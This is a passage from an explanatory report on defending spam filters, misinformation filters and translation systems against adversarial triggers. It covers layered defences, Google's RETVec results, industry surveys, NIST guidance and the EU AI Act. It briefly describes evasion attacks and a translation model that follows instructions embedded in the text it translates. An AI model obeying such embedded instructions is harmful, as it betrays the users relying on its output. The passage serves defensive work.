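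For those, it makes more sense to limit the damage a wrong decision can do. A company can require staff to phone a supplier on a known number before they pay into a new account, and require an AI assistant to ask before it forwards an invoice. A fraudulent email may still reach the inbox, but it earns the attacker less. This works even if nobody discovers the trigger. One engineer whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed took this approach, asking "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

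The same principle protects people from a filter's false alarms. Quarantining a doubtful email does less damage than deleting it, since the recipient can still get it back.

### What suits each of the three uses

| Measure | Step it makes more expensive | Mail | Misinformation filters | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or rounded scores | Finding a trigger | Useful | Useful | Little use, because the translation itself reveals the error |
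| Query limits | Finding a trigger | Useful, including limits on new senders | Useful, as limits on posting | Useful, but business customers need high limits |
| Sender or account history | Reusing it | Strong | Strong against new or linked accounts | Usually unavailable |
| Link and attachment checks | Reusing it | Strong, except against text-only fraud | Useful against scams | Usually irrelevant |
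| Several models | Finding and reusing it | Useful | Useful | The main automatic check |
| Blocking known strings | Reusing it for long | Fast | Fast | Possible, but the user still needs a translation |
| Human review | Gaining from errors | Doubtful or sampled messages | Posts that spread widely | Important documents |
| Limits on damage | Gaining from errors | Quarantine, payment checks | Slower sharing while reviewers check | Warnings, no automatic action |

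Mail filters have the most information to use besides the text. Platforms that look for misinformation or scams can also check how old an account is, what it posted before and who shares its posts. If 200 accounts created in the same week all share one story, the pattern looks suspicious even if a trigger in the text fools the model.

However, this kind of evidence arrives late, because a platform can't study how people share a post until they have shared it. It is also weak when ordinary users spread a false story they believe, since their accounts look normal. A platform could limit the reach of a fast-spreading post until someone has checked it, but that would also delay true news. Public trials of these measures against universal triggers are hard to find.

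A translation system usually has only the text to work with, so the obvious check is to compare its output with a second system's. In the 2020 experiments, only 8.8% of the opposite-word attacks prepared on an ordinary translation model also worked on Google's system, so a trigger that damages one translation will often leave the other intact. The two systems should be as different as possible, because the same plain instruction might divert both if they are general-purpose language models. Google Translate's Classic mode, by contrast, translated the instructions that Advanced mode followed.

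Comparing the two translations word by word would produce too many false alarms, because good translations differ. In the 2020 study, even models trained on identical data scored only 62.1 out of 100 for overlap with each other. Checking for missing sentences and changed numbers or names would work better, and would catch a translation that turns 100°F into 22°C. Comparing the lengths would catch many attacks that make the translator drop half of the text.

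The program can then show a specific warning, such as "the second paragraph may be missing". Readers who don't know the source language can ask someone who does. For a contract, a medical record or a police investigation, a qualified person should check the translation even without a warning, because a fluent false translation could fool both systems. Such checks are too expensive for social media posts.

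### What Google and Microsoft report

Google's most detailed figures are for RETVec, the text encoder in Gmail's spam filter. It encodes the characters of each word and passes them through a small network with about 200,000 parameters, instead of looking up words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Google trained it on deliberately altered text so that it would represent "funding" and a misspelled version similarly. It works on any language, and the text doesn't need to be cleaned first.

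According to Google (2023), replacing the filter's previous component with RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. The change also cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Google made these measurements itself and didn't publish the test data or the original detection rate.

The 38% increase in detection can't apply to Gmail as a whole, which Google says blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that the share of spam the detector missed fell by nearly 18%. If both figures describe the same mail, the detector must have caught about 32% of the spam before the change and 44% after it. Those rates would be plausible for a text classifier tested alone, or only on mail that had passed earlier checks.

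RETVec makes altered spellings and invisible characters less useful to spammers. It probably does much less against a trigger made of correctly spelled words, because it represents those words accurately and leaves the classifier to evaluate them. Google mentions keyword stuffing as another spammer trick but gives no separate result for it. Google doesn't appear to have updated the RETVec figures since 2023.

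Microsoft reports that over 99% of the loan-offer messages triggered layers that didn't rely on the invisible characters. This is better evidence for layered filtering. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes from the figure that the evasion failed. That's probably right for the campaign as a whole, though the figure doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Neither company has published a test of its complete filter against a universal trigger.

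### How many organisations test for attacks

Surveys suggest that few organisations were prepared for attacks on their models in the early 2020s. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, including one that provided translation services. Three said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they didn't, and the other three gave no usable answer. Ten chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose evasion.

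One security analyst considered such attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. If customers of a shared decision model also leave robustness to the provider, there may be nobody testing how the model behaves in each customer's application.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of those cases were evasion, and two of the three, involving self-driving vehicles, may have been accidents.

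One respondent had seen users test different comments to learn what set off the organisation's spam and abuse models, then share what they learned to help others evade the models. This is rare first-hand evidence that people pass on such knowledge, as Wallace and colleagues predicted. The respondent didn't say whether the advice worked or included fixed phrases.

Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that attackers couldn't access the model's input data. That can be a good reason in a factory or a hospital, but it doesn't apply to a spam filter, because strangers write its input.

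Newer surveys don't show how common testing is. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for auditing how robust an AI system is, and 81.2% of the ratings indicated agreement. But practitioners who agree with a requirement may not carry out such audits, and robustness here covers noisy or changing data as well as attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks, but they surveyed only 12 professionals. None of these surveys measured how many organisations test for universal triggers.

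### What NIST and EU law require

An operator starting to test its system can use the NIST taxonomy as a checklist. For a conventional filter, the relevant entries include evasion, black-box evasion and model extraction, which is NIST's term for copying a model. For a translator or filter built on a general-purpose language model, indirect prompt injection is also relevant. Vassilev and colleagues also discuss defences and their limits but don't say how much risk is acceptable. NIST's guidance is voluntary.

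Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and providers that break their obligations can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues explain. Spam filters normally fall outside this duty. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives them as an example of minimal-risk systems, which have no particular obligations. The law firm CMS also classes them as minimal risk, and its list of high-risk areas doesn't include content moderation.

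Whether a translation system is high-risk depends on its intended use. An ordinary translation app isn't high-risk just because someone might use it for an important document. A system intended for asylum cases or courts might be, since both are among the high-risk areas. Even there, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such preparation.

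This exemption makes sense if a person will check the translation before relying on it. But if the official deciding an asylum claim can't read the original, a missing sentence could affect the outcome as much as an error in a system the Act regulates. Under provisional changes described by the law firm Faegre Drinker, providers who rely on the exemption would have to document their assessment.

The same package of changes delays the duties of providers of high-risk systems. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, the provisional agreement of May 2026 moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
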